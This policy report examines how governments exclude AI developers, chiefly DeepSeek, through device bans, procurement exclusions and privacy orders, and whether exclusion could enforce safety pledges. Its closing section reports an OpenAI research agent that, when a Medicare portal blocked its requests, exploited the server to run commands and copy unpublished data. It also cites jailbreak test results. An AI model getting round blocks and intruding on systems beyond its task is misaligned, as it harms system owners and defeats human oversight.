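# Government device bans and procurement exclusions aimed at specific AI developers

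## How a government shuts out a single AI developer

Since January 2025, governments including those of Italy and Taiwan have barred specific AI developers from official devices, public contracts or the entire national market. Most of these bans target DeepSeek, a Chinese company, but in 2026 the Pentagon also excluded Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Officials have mostly cited security, fearing that sensitive data would reach another government or that a supplier could tamper with systems the state relies on.

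A government that has excluded a company can also set conditions for readmitting it. Governments might therefore be able to use exclusion for more than security, by making developers join and keep a safety pledge, a public commitment to test for and limit serious risks from their models. The existing exclusions had other purposes, so whether this would succeed depends a good deal on how they work in practice.

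### The four instruments

A *device ban* bars staff from installing or using a named product on government-owned devices or networks. For example, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

A *procurement exclusion* is a rule that bars a government, and often its contractors, from buying or using a named supplier's products. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued one against DeepSeek in July 2026 for federal civilian agencies.

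A *national block* is an order barring a company from offering a service to a country's public, so it affects households and private firms as well as officials. In 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian security company, from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the United States, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *BOD 17-01*.

A *vetted-vendor rule* admits or favours suppliers that meet stated conditions, and so excludes the rest without naming them. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency of the US government, has added contract provisions that require contractors to protect government data when large AI models process it, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports. A supplier that cannot provide that protection loses the contract.

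### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier. High-Flyer owned and funded the new company, and Liang personally still held about two thirds of it in November 2026, after outside investors had invested. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a large language model, along with a free chatbot. A week later the chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

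DeepSeek released R1 in two forms, which is much of the reason the company is difficult to exclude. The chatbot is a *hosted service*, meaning that the model runs on DeepSeek's own servers and people use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. DeepSeek also released R1 with *open weights*, meaning that it published the model's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model answers. Anyone with enough hardware can download R1 and run it, and the permissive MIT licence also allows them to modify it and sell the result. They don't need an account with DeepSeek, and the company may never know they are using its model.

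The obvious risk with DeepSeek's hosted service is to data, because whatever a user types goes to the company's servers. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, made this central to his case against DeepSeek. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, he cited servers in China, Chinese laws that give the government wide latitude to obtain company data, and the personal details and "digital fingerprints" that the service collects. CyberScoop adds that some of his concerns could also apply to American models, since every chatbot works by taking in what people type.

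Almost none of this applies to a copy of the weights on a computer that has no connection to DeepSeek. The remaining worry is the model's own behaviour. DHS warned that DeepSeek's models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. It also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities. For that second warning, it cited research that had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Those flaws are a good reason to keep the app off officials' phones, but only a weak reason to distrust the weights on an isolated server.

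### One model, three uses

Suppose a civilian agency has received 40,000 public comments on a draft regulation and an official wants a summary. She could paste them into DeepSeek's app on her work phone. The agency's engineers could download a DeepSeek model and run it on a server in their own building. The agency could also buy a comment-analysis product that an American software firm built on DeepSeek's weights and sells under another name. The official would get much the same summary each time, but the four instruments do not cover the three uses equally well.

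| | DeepSeek's app on a work phone | Open weights on the agency's server | A contractor's product built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device ban | Reaches it | Reaches it if the order covers DeepSeek's models as well as its app | Usually misses it, because the product carries another company's name |
| Procurement exclusion | Misses it unless the order adds a duty to remove, because the app is free | Misses it unless the order adds a duty to remove, because the weights are free | Reaches it if the order extends to third-party products |
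| National block | Reaches it, along with every private phone in the country | Misses a copy that the agency already holds | Misses it if the block covers only DeepSeek's own service |
| Vetted-vendor rule | Misses it, because the agency signs no contract | Misses it, because the agency signs no contract | Reaches it if the conditions apply to the model inside the product |

Several of the gaps exist because purchasing rules don't apply when an official installs a free app. To get round this, DHS told agencies both to keep DeepSeek and its affiliates out of procurement and to remove certain products from their systems. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) quotes the text, which covers DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors whose civilian contracts contain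 the relevant clause must make a reasonable inquiry into what they and their subcontractors have supplied or used, and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of identifying it. The official therefore may not use any of the three ways of summarising the comments unless her agency obtains an exception.

The Pentagon and intelligence agencies might treat a contractor's product differently because they have their own orders against DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the orders don't all define the forbidden products the same way, and that the civilian order is broader because it covers products developed using DeepSeek.

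The DHS order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, so the software firm can still sell its product to banks and hospitals. This is one form of *leakage*, the share of an intended penalty that the target escapes. DeepSeek earned nothing from the copy on the agency's server, so removing it may make the agency safer but doesn't reduce DeepSeek's revenue.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

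American officials restricted other technology companies' products before they restricted those of AI developers. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a binding operational directive ordering federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software. A 2014 information security law lets DHS give agencies such compulsory instructions. DHS's *Removal of Kaspersky-Branded Products* (2017) gave them 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. Antivirus programs have deep access to the files on a machine, and DHS was concerned about ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, as Data Center Knowledge's *US Bans All Kaspersky Lab Products From Federal Agencies* reported at the time. The directive did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, a gap that DHS tried to close in DeepSeek's case.

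Congress built on the Kaspersky directive with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). An interagency council recommends that the government stop buying a named source's products, remove them, or both, and the head of DHS, the Pentagon or the intelligence community decides whether to issue the order. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the first order came only in September 2025, against a Swiss data protection company. The orders against DeepSeek are based on the same act.

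Congress named Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, in Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018 (Light Reading, *US Government Agencies Barred From Buying Huawei, ZTE Tech*, 2018). Its two main prohibitions took effect a year apart, according to the government's summary, *Section 889 Policies*. Part A, in force since 13 August 2019, forbids agencies to buy any system in which the companies' equipment is a substantial or essential component. Part B, which followed a year later, is much broader. It forbids agencies to contract with a firm that itself uses any such system, even if the use has nothing to do with the contract. The DeepSeek order is milder on this point, since it forbids contractors to use DeepSeek in performing civilian contracts but does not restrict its use in the rest of their business.

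Section 889 allows waivers. According to the text reproduced on the contracting site Wifcon, a firm can ask an agency for up to two more years if it gives a compelling justification and a plan to phase out the equipment. The Director of National Intelligence can also waive the rule on security grounds. These waivers help Huawei's customers but don't include any steps Huawei could take to get off the list.

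In December 2022 Congress passed the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which covered TikTok and any successor app from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, or a company ByteDance owns. Two months later, the White House budget office put the act into effect with *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (Young, 2023), which directed agencies to remove the app. In June 2023 a purchasing rule extended the ban to equipment that contractors use for federal work, including employees' own phones (Federal Register, *Prohibition on a ByteDance Covered Application*, 2023).

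In January 2026 a group of mostly American investors took a majority of TikTok's US business, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. In July the Justice Department concluded that the act no longer applied, because Congress had banned TikTok only under its old ownership, as CBS News reported in *DOJ says it's no longer illegal to download TikTok on federal devices*. On 10 August the budget office withdrew its guidance. Its current director, Vought (2026), wrote in *Rescission of M-23-13* that "TikTok may be used on government devices." The change in ownership was the main reason, but the department's lawyers also cited changes to the recommendation algorithm and the cybersecurity programme, according to The Straits Times' *White House lifts curbs on TikTok use on US government devices*. The company's conduct therefore mattered too, but only conduct related to Chinese influence and federal data.

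### What a safety pledge would add

Safety pledges deal with a different kind of danger. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not DeepSeek. *Frontier* here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones.

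Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agrees to assess the risks of its models, including before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It must explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and if it cannot keep them there, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in France. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", and the text provides no penalty for companies that break the commitments or never make them.

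An *outsider penalty*, a disadvantage large enough to make joining an agreement better than staying out, would supply part of what is missing. For instance, a government might buy AI models only from developers that had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. A company that skipped the tests to save money would then lose public contracts.

Excluding developers that haven't signed safety commitments would work only if officials could tell which developers keep them, and a signature is poor evidence of that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found a median score of about 18%. Many of the promises were so vague that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. A government that excluded non-signatories might therefore do little more than reward companies for wording their commitments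 well.

Whether exclusion could serve as an outsider penalty at all depends on details that differ a great deal from country to country. Five questions bring them out, and each of the cases that follow has to answer them:

1. What triggered the exclusion? A fear about where data goes calls for a different remedy from a quarrel over contract terms or a scandal over harmful images.
2. Under what authority did the government act? This settles who can undo the measure. The budget office could withdraw its TikTok guidance in a one-paragraph memo once the lawyers had cleared the way, whereas only Congress can take Huawei's name out of Section 889.
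3. How far did it reach? An order may stop at the app on an official's phone, or extend to open weights, contractors' products and the general public.
4. What was the *exit route*, the steps by which the developer could get the exclusion lifted? A company that has no way back has no reason to change its behaviour.
5. Did the developer's safety conduct matter? If testing, a published framework or a signed pledge made no difference to who was shut out or let back in, then exclusion as governments now practise it gives developers no reason to sign.

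## Italy and South Korea: privacy regulators against DeepSeek

Data protection authorities in Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek's service within a month of R1's release. Both objected to how the company handled personal data, and in both countries the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores. It returned to the Korean stores ten weeks later. The Italian authority's order was still in force after a year.

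### Italy's three-day case

On 28 January 2025 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, wrote to the two Chinese companies that run DeepSeek's service. According to the Garante's *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data in China. Two consumer groups also filed a complaint urging the Garante to intervene, Corriere Toscano reported in *Altroconsumo ed Euroconsumers segnalano DeepSeek al Garante Privacy*.

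The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU. DeepSeek replied the next day that the law did not apply to its activities. It said it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed its app from Italian app stores.

On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app had gone from both stores, but found that the website still worked for anyone who had already registered. It concluded from this that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied. It issued its order the same day.

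The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* lists the breaches. DeepSeek published its privacy policy only in English and did not explain the legal basis for each use of people's data. It had no representative in the EU. It stored the data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the duty to keep data secure. DeepSeek's reply to the regulator left the main questions unanswered, which made its position worse because the GDPR obliges companies to cooperate with regulators.

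The Garante relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. It imposed a "definitive limitation" on DeepSeek's processing of the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. But it reserved the right to decide differently once the investigation was over. DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court.

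The Garante's order against DeepSeek had no end date and did not say what the company had to do to get it lifted. DeepSeek could treat the listed breaches as things to fix, but the Garante did not promise that fixing them would be enough. This did not rule out a resolution. After the Garante forced ChatGPT to stop operating in Italy in March 2023, OpenAI satisfied the regulator within weeks, while DeepSeek acted far more slowly in its own case.

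### What the order did not stop

Italy's measure is sometimes listed with the device bans of early 2025, but it is closer to a national block. The Garante's order restricted what DeepSeek could do with data. It set no rules on what Italian officials could install, so a civil servant who opened DeepSeek on an office computer did not violate it.

The block was incomplete, however. The Garante addressed its order to DeepSeek and did not direct internet providers to block the website. In December 2025, officials at a different Italian authority typed "Ciao, come stai?" (hello, how are you?) into DeepSeek's chat page, and the chatbot replied that it was well and always ready to help. They filed the exchange as evidence that DeepSeek was not a search engine, a point that mattered in a dispute over which regulator had jurisdiction. The service was thus still answering Italians ten months after the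 Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process their data.

Even the most visible effect, the loss of the app, resulted from a decision DeepSeek made the day before the order. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but these are hard to enforce because DeepSeek has no offices outside China. Other European regulators had the same difficulty. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner urged Apple and Google to take the app down as illegal content, and both declined, according to Christakis in *DeepSeek and the China data question*.

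The order also does not apply to the open weights, because DeepSeek processes no data when an Italian company runs R1 on its own server.

### The case over false answers

The officials who greeted the chatbot worked for the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), which enforces Italian competition and consumer law. On 2 April 2025, the AGCM opened its own case against DeepSeek, unrelated to privacy. It alleged that DeepSeek did too little to warn users about *hallucinations*, answers in which a model states something inaccurate or invented. DeepSeek did show a notice, but it was in English and read only "AI-generated, for reference only" or similar words.

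DeepSeek, which had denied being in the Italian market, asked to see the file in August, attended a hearing in September, and offered commitments that it revised twice. AGCM (2025) accepted them on 16 December and made them binding. DeepSeek agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian under the chat box, another on the sign-up page, and a third inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also agreed to translate its terms of use into Italian, which AGCM described as the site's first customisation for any country, and promised technical work to make its models hallucinate less.

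AGCM closed the case without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law or imposing a fine. If DeepSeek fails to keep its commitments, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated failures it can suspend the business for up to 30 days.

One of the two Italian authorities has required DeepSeek to put a clearer warning on the page where Italians register, even though the other forbids it to process those users' data.

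In early 2026 Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, wrote that the Garante's ban remained in force. The Garante does not appear to have announced the result of its investigation or lifted the order since, so the ban probably still stands in late 2026. On 30 April 2026 AGCM announced the end of its own case, along with similar settlements with the French developer Mistral and a smaller service, NOVA AI (PPC Land, 2026). DeepSeek had 90 days from the December decision to carry out its commitments and 120 days from formal notice to report back. It is unclear whether it has done either.

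### South Korea's two responses

In the first week of February 2025, South Korea's trade, foreign and defence ministries each imposed their own device bans, blocking DeepSeek on their networks. On 7 February the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, told the public to be careful with the service but did not restrict it, according to The Korea Times' *Korea advises caution over DeepSeek use due to security concerns* (2025).

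The commission had already written to DeepSeek on 31 January to ask how it handled personal data, and had begun its own tests of the app. DeepSeek responded quite differently than it had to Italy's regulator two days earlier. On 10 February it appointed a Korean law firm as its agent, then admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law in its global launch and offered to cooperate.

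The commission expected the repairs to take a while and recommended that DeepSeek stop offering the app in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and downloads ended at 6 p.m. on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained available to everyone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. Nam Seok, the commission's head of investigations, said that blocking a service on the internet was "not easy". The commission asked existing users not to type personal information into the chatbot.

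The commission proposed that DeepSeek suspend downloads but never ordered it to. The suspension was therefore legally voluntary, as Nam later stressed, and not a national block. Still, the commission's chairman, Ko Hak-su, said in March that both sides would have to agree that DeepSeek was ready before downloads resumed.

### What the commission found and what DeepSeek changed

The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling the users or getting their consent. One of the Chinese companies, a ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider called Volcano Engine, had been receiving the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required sending users' prompts.

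DeepSeek had fixed many of the problems before the commission announced them. The table combines the findings from Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) with the changes from The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* and *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

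| Problem | What DeepSeek had done by 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|
| It did not tell users that their data went to four foreign companies | Disclosed the four transfers and said that users could refuse them |
| It sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine | Stopped sending them, in March or April depending on the report. The commission had not yet verified that the old ones were gone |
| It had no privacy policy in Korean | Published one, with a section on Korean law |
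| Users could not keep their prompts out of AI training | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| It did not check whether new users were under 14 | Added an age check |
| Its policy claimed the right to record typing patterns | Deleted the clause and said that it had never collected such data |

The commission framed its main demands as *correction recommendations*, which it uses for clear breaches of the law. A company may decline one, but if it accepts within ten days, the recommendation has the force of a formal order. DeepSeek would then have to report its progress within 60 days, and the commission planned at least two follow-up checks. Nam said DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads if it accepted and carried out the recommendations.

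The app returned to both stores on 28 April, four days after the announcement, and DeepSeek did not have to meet all of the commission's demands first. One of the central demands was that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, and an official said the commission could confirm the deletion only after receiving documents from the company. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, a regulatory timeline, marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

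It is unclear whether the ministries still block DeepSeek, though they may well do so. None appears to have announced a reversal. Anyone in the country can download the app again, but its return did not oblige the ministries to lift their blocks, since the commission had negotiated over the service offered to the public and the ministries control their own networks. DeepSeek's concessions also did little to address the risk of a defence official entering a confidential document, because opting out of training does not keep the document off a server in China.

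### Why Korea's suspension ended

A simple explanation is that DeepSeek wanted Korean users and didn't much care about Italian ones. There is some direct evidence for the first half. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025), Ko said in March that DeepSeek "considers the Korean market important". But DeepSeek told the Garante that it had no plans for Italy.

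The AGCM case suggests that this explanation is incomplete. DeepSeek was willing to take part in a hearing, revise an offer twice and translate its terms for Italian users once an Italian authority gave it a procedure for settling. Italian consumer law lets a company propose commitments and, if the authority accepts them, avoid a finding against it. The Korean commission likewise told DeepSeek what to change and kept talking to it while it made the changes. The Garante, whose jurisdiction DeepSeek had flatly denied, went straight to a ban and didn't state how it could be lifted.

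Christakis attributes DeepSeek's quick cooperation partly to the Korean commission's enforcement record, which includes ordering the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data. DeepSeek therefore had reason to think that stalling would bring worse consequences than losing a few months of downloads.

Then there is the price of compliance, which I think matters at least as much as procedure and which was lower in Korea.

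The commission let DeepSeek keep sending data to China as long as it told users and let them refuse, whereas the Garante treated storage in China as a breach in itself. DeepSeek has since addressed some of the Garante's complaints that were easier to fix. It appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, after Greek enforcement action, and its privacy policy now lets European users opt out of training. But Christakis found that it had taken "no meaningful steps" on storage in China, and it offers Europeans no way to keep their data elsewhere.

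This complaint is also hard to rebut, because the Garante relied on the duty to keep data secure, which applies even when a company collects data directly from users. Several European regulators accused DeepSeek of illegally transferring data to China. Christakis considers that charge weak, because users send their data straight to a Chinese company and the EU's own guidelines say that the transfer rules don't cover direct collection. To satisfy the security duty, DeepSeek might have to build or rent servers outside China and show that Chinese authorities could not demand the data on them, which would cost much more than writing a new privacy policy.

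The Korean case is therefore good evidence that a developer that wants access to a market will comply with a regulator's conditions when they are clear and fairly easy to meet. It doesn't show that DeepSeek would have accepted burdensome ones.

### Personal data and model safety

South Korea's commission enforces privacy law, so none of its conditions concerned what DeepSeek's models could do. It did not ask for tests of whether the models would help someone make a weapon, or for a threshold beyond which DeepSeek would hold a model back. Ko even said that companies' use of open-source models, including DeepSeek's, was "something to be encouraged", provided that regulators watched for security problems.

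A developer can satisfy a privacy regulator and still release models with weak safeguards. In October 2025, five months after the app's return, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of DeepSeek models that it had run on its own machines. It used 17 known *jailbreaks*, which are ways of phrasing a request to bypass a model's safeguards. Christakis reports that the DeepSeek models complied with 94–100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5–12% for the American models tested. Korea's privacy conditions could not have changed these results because they governed data handling and did not alter the model.

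The closest thing to a safety condition in either country is DeepSeek's promise to AGCM to reduce hallucinations. DeepSeek said it would filter its training data more carefully, train its models further on specialised questions and answers, and give them access to up-to-date sources. It made this commitment about the model itself to settle a case, but the commitment includes no target or test, and AGCM considered the warnings sufficient without it. An official can confirm in a minute that a warning appears in Italian, but to find out whether the model hallucinates less, AGCM would need to choose a set of questions, test successive versions and decide how much improvement was enough.

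DeepSeek got back into the Korean app stores by rewriting a policy, adding some controls and cutting off one flow of data, none of which required it to delay a model. Regulators can also attach conditions to a model's output, as they did when xAI's chatbot Grok was later readmitted on undertakings about harmful images. A pledge like the Seoul commitments would be much more demanding, because it could oblige a developer to abandon a release and lose its sales in every country at once.

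## Taiwan, Australia and US states: bans on government devices

While privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea acted on behalf of the public, other governments told their own staff, as employers, not to use DeepSeek. These bans came over the same few weeks, from Taiwan and Texas on 31 January 2025, Australia on 4 February, and New York and Virginia a week later. Because these governments owned the phones and ran the networks, they could ban DeepSeek from them without proving that it had broken a law or getting the company's agreement.

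### Taiwan's rule on dangerous products

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told government departments not to use DeepSeek, mainly because of its Chinese origin. The ministry called it "a Chinese product" that sent data across borders and could leak it, according to Taipei Times (2025). China claims Taiwan as its territory and threatens it militarily, so Taiwanese officials have long been wary of Chinese technology.

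The ministry based the ban on existing rules. In 2019 the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, issued principles that restrict government use of products that endanger national information security, and the ministry declared DeepSeek to be such a product, as BlockTempo reported. It also cited the cabinet's guidelines on generative AI, which forbid officials to give any chatbot confidential or personal information. The ban went further than the guidelines because it also stopped officials from using DeepSeek for work that involved no such information, such as translating a published press release.

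It is a little unclear how binding the first announcement was. Despite its title, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* describes the measure as a warning "advising" agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to restrict the product. The next day, the Taipei Times (2025) reported a ban covering central and local government, public schools, state-owned companies, government-endowed foundations and people working on critical infrastructure, though the ministry did not explain how it would enforce the ban. *All agencies prohibited from using DeepSeek* (Garcia, 2025) reports that on 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a prohibition for all government agencies.

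On 10 February, Taiwan's digital minister, Yennun Huang, said that the ban would continue but that his ministry planned to evaluate DeepSeek's capabilities, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). Later slides from the cabinet's cybersecurity council, 行政院國家資通安全會報, mention tests in which DeepSeek resisted jailbreaks poorly and lacked added safeguards. It is unclear whether these tests were part of the evaluation Huang described.

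The slides matter because governments have rarely cited a model's behaviour under test as a reason for a device ban. But the test result came after the ban, and the same slide also lists DeepSeek's mainland Chinese origin as a reason to keep it out. Better safeguards alone would probably not have got DeepSeek readmitted, because they would not change where it comes from.

The slides also show the ban spreading from devices to contracts. On 20 May 2025 Taiwan's public procurement commission revised the standard government contract to bar suppliers from using DeepSeek in the work. The new terms cover a consultant who drafts a ministry report on her own laptop, which a device ban would not reach. Later that year the legislature amended the Cyber Security Management Act to give the restriction on dangerous products a statutory basis, so a future cabinet could not simply drop it.

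### Australia's direction of 4 February 2025

Australia's ban took effect at 10:30 on a Tuesday night, following advice from the intelligence agencies, according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*. Stephanie Foster, the top official in the Department of Home Affairs, wrote that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk" to the government. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, she cited DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data without going through a court and in breach of Australian law.

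Foster issued the ban as a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the federal government's security rules. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the secretary of Home Affairs may issue such directions after considering advice from technical agencies, and the head of each entity must follow them. Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) notes that the framework is government policy. A secretary could therefore presumably withdraw a direction without going to parliament.

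The direction applied to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", roughly the federal departments and agencies without a separate legal identity. They had to find and remove DeepSeek's products, block access to them and prevent new installations. They also had to report their compliance to Home Affairs, according to Senator Paterson's *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers*. Public servants and politicians could keep the app on personal phones that did not connect to government networks.

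An agency could seek an exemption only if it needed DeepSeek for national security or regulatory work, including law enforcement. Helping staff summarise documents would not qualify. The 2023 TikTok ban was less strict, as an agency's chief security officer could approve use for any "legitimate business reason", which might include a health department's vaccination campaign.

The national broadcaster ABC, Australia Post and NBN Co, which operates the national broadband network, were exempt from the direction because they are corporate entities, but all three blocked DeepSeek anyway, according to Information Age's *DeepSeek banned at NBN, ABC, AusPost*. The ABC told staff that it was "not obliged to adhere" but had assessed the privacy and security risks and agreed with the government. The private telecoms companies TPG and Optus blocked DeepSeek for their workers, and Telstra limited access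 to it. Macquarie University told staff not to use DeepSeek on any project with federal, state or territory government funding, even though Foster had addressed her direction to government entities.

A government's device ban can therefore spread well beyond its own devices. The Australian organisations gave their own reasons and might have acted without the government's example. But a security team that has never examined DeepSeek can save work by copying a department that can consult intelligence agencies.

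### What the Australian states exempted

The New South Wales Department of Customer Service blocked DeepSeek in late January, a few days before the federal government did. It gave a more modest explanation than the federal government, saying it was restricting access "consistent with the approach taken for many new and emerging applications", according to iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*. Most other states and territories then followed the federal direction, some of them closely. The Queensland Government's *Restricted applications, products and web services policy*, for instance, lists TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky with the matching federal direction beside each.

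The state texts differ in whom they cover and how much flexibility they allow. The table compares three of them: the South Australian Government ruling, the Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* and the WA Government's *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services* (2025).

| | South Australia | Victoria | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public sector agencies and others generally subject to a minister's direction | Public service bodies and public entities, which must also manage contractors and vendors with access to government networks, data or devices | Entities under the state's cybersecurity policy |
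| Exemptions | National security and regulatory work, for a limited time | Law enforcement and regulatory work | None in the text |
| Open weights on a government server | Outside the ban, on conditions | Outside the ban, on the same conditions | No separate rule |
| Checking | Each agency's head answers for compliance | A body that departs from the guideline must give written reasons | Entities had to report by 19 February 2025 |

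The conditions of Victoria's exemption suggest how dangerous officials thought DeepSeek was. An investigator who needs the app must use a separate device with no access to official information, log in with a generic email address and enter only public material. Staff must store the device away from sensitive conversations when it is not in use, and delete the app when they no longer need it.

South Australia and Victoria both exempt open-source language models from their bans if "the entire codebase is available for inspection", the model runs locally on a government system and the agency takes suitable precautions. The two states use identical wording, which probably comes from the federal direction that both were following.

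This distinction is sensible, since a local copy sends nothing to DeepSeek, but the condition about the codebase is hard to apply. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the code for running them, but has not published all the data and software it used to train them. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. An agency could reasonably conclude either that R1 meets the condition or that almost no large model does.

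In October 2025 Foster made the federal bans part of a standing system by directing agencies to follow a Commonwealth Technology Standard. The standard includes a "deny list" of products that agencies must remove and keep off their systems. Home Affairs had publicly named only TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky as entries, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*. Agencies had until 31 October to remove anything on the list and must also remove products added later, Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reported. Home Affairs can now exclude another AI developer by adding its products to the list.

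### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI system took non-public files from an Australian government website. The company was using an *agent*, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to research spending on medicines. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

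Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. It also copied unpublished health statistics, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

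OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while reviewing billions of past runs. It waited about a month to tell anyone in Australia, then emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

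Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the intrusion unacceptable and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government ordered departments at the end of September to check the security of their outdated computer systems.

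On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover hacking by agents and misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government released the recommendations but not the review's findings. It plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent serious misconduct by their AI. Companies that report promptly could get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

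OpenAI will probably face no penalty over the Medicare portal. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, admitted to a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response was not good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had let it warn New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

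Australia appears never to have restricted officials' use of OpenAI's products. The reported recommendations concern incident reporting, criminal law and the security of government systems. Marles argued that Australia had to engage with the leading AI companies because AI was "not a technology we can run away from".

### Why Australia treated the two companies differently

Australia excluded DeepSeek without publishing any evidence that the company had misused government data, but continued to allow OpenAI's products after one of OpenAI's agents had broken into a government server. This is to some extent a double standard. But banning public servants from using OpenAI's products would not have protected the server, because the agent came in from the public internet through a page that anyone could visit.

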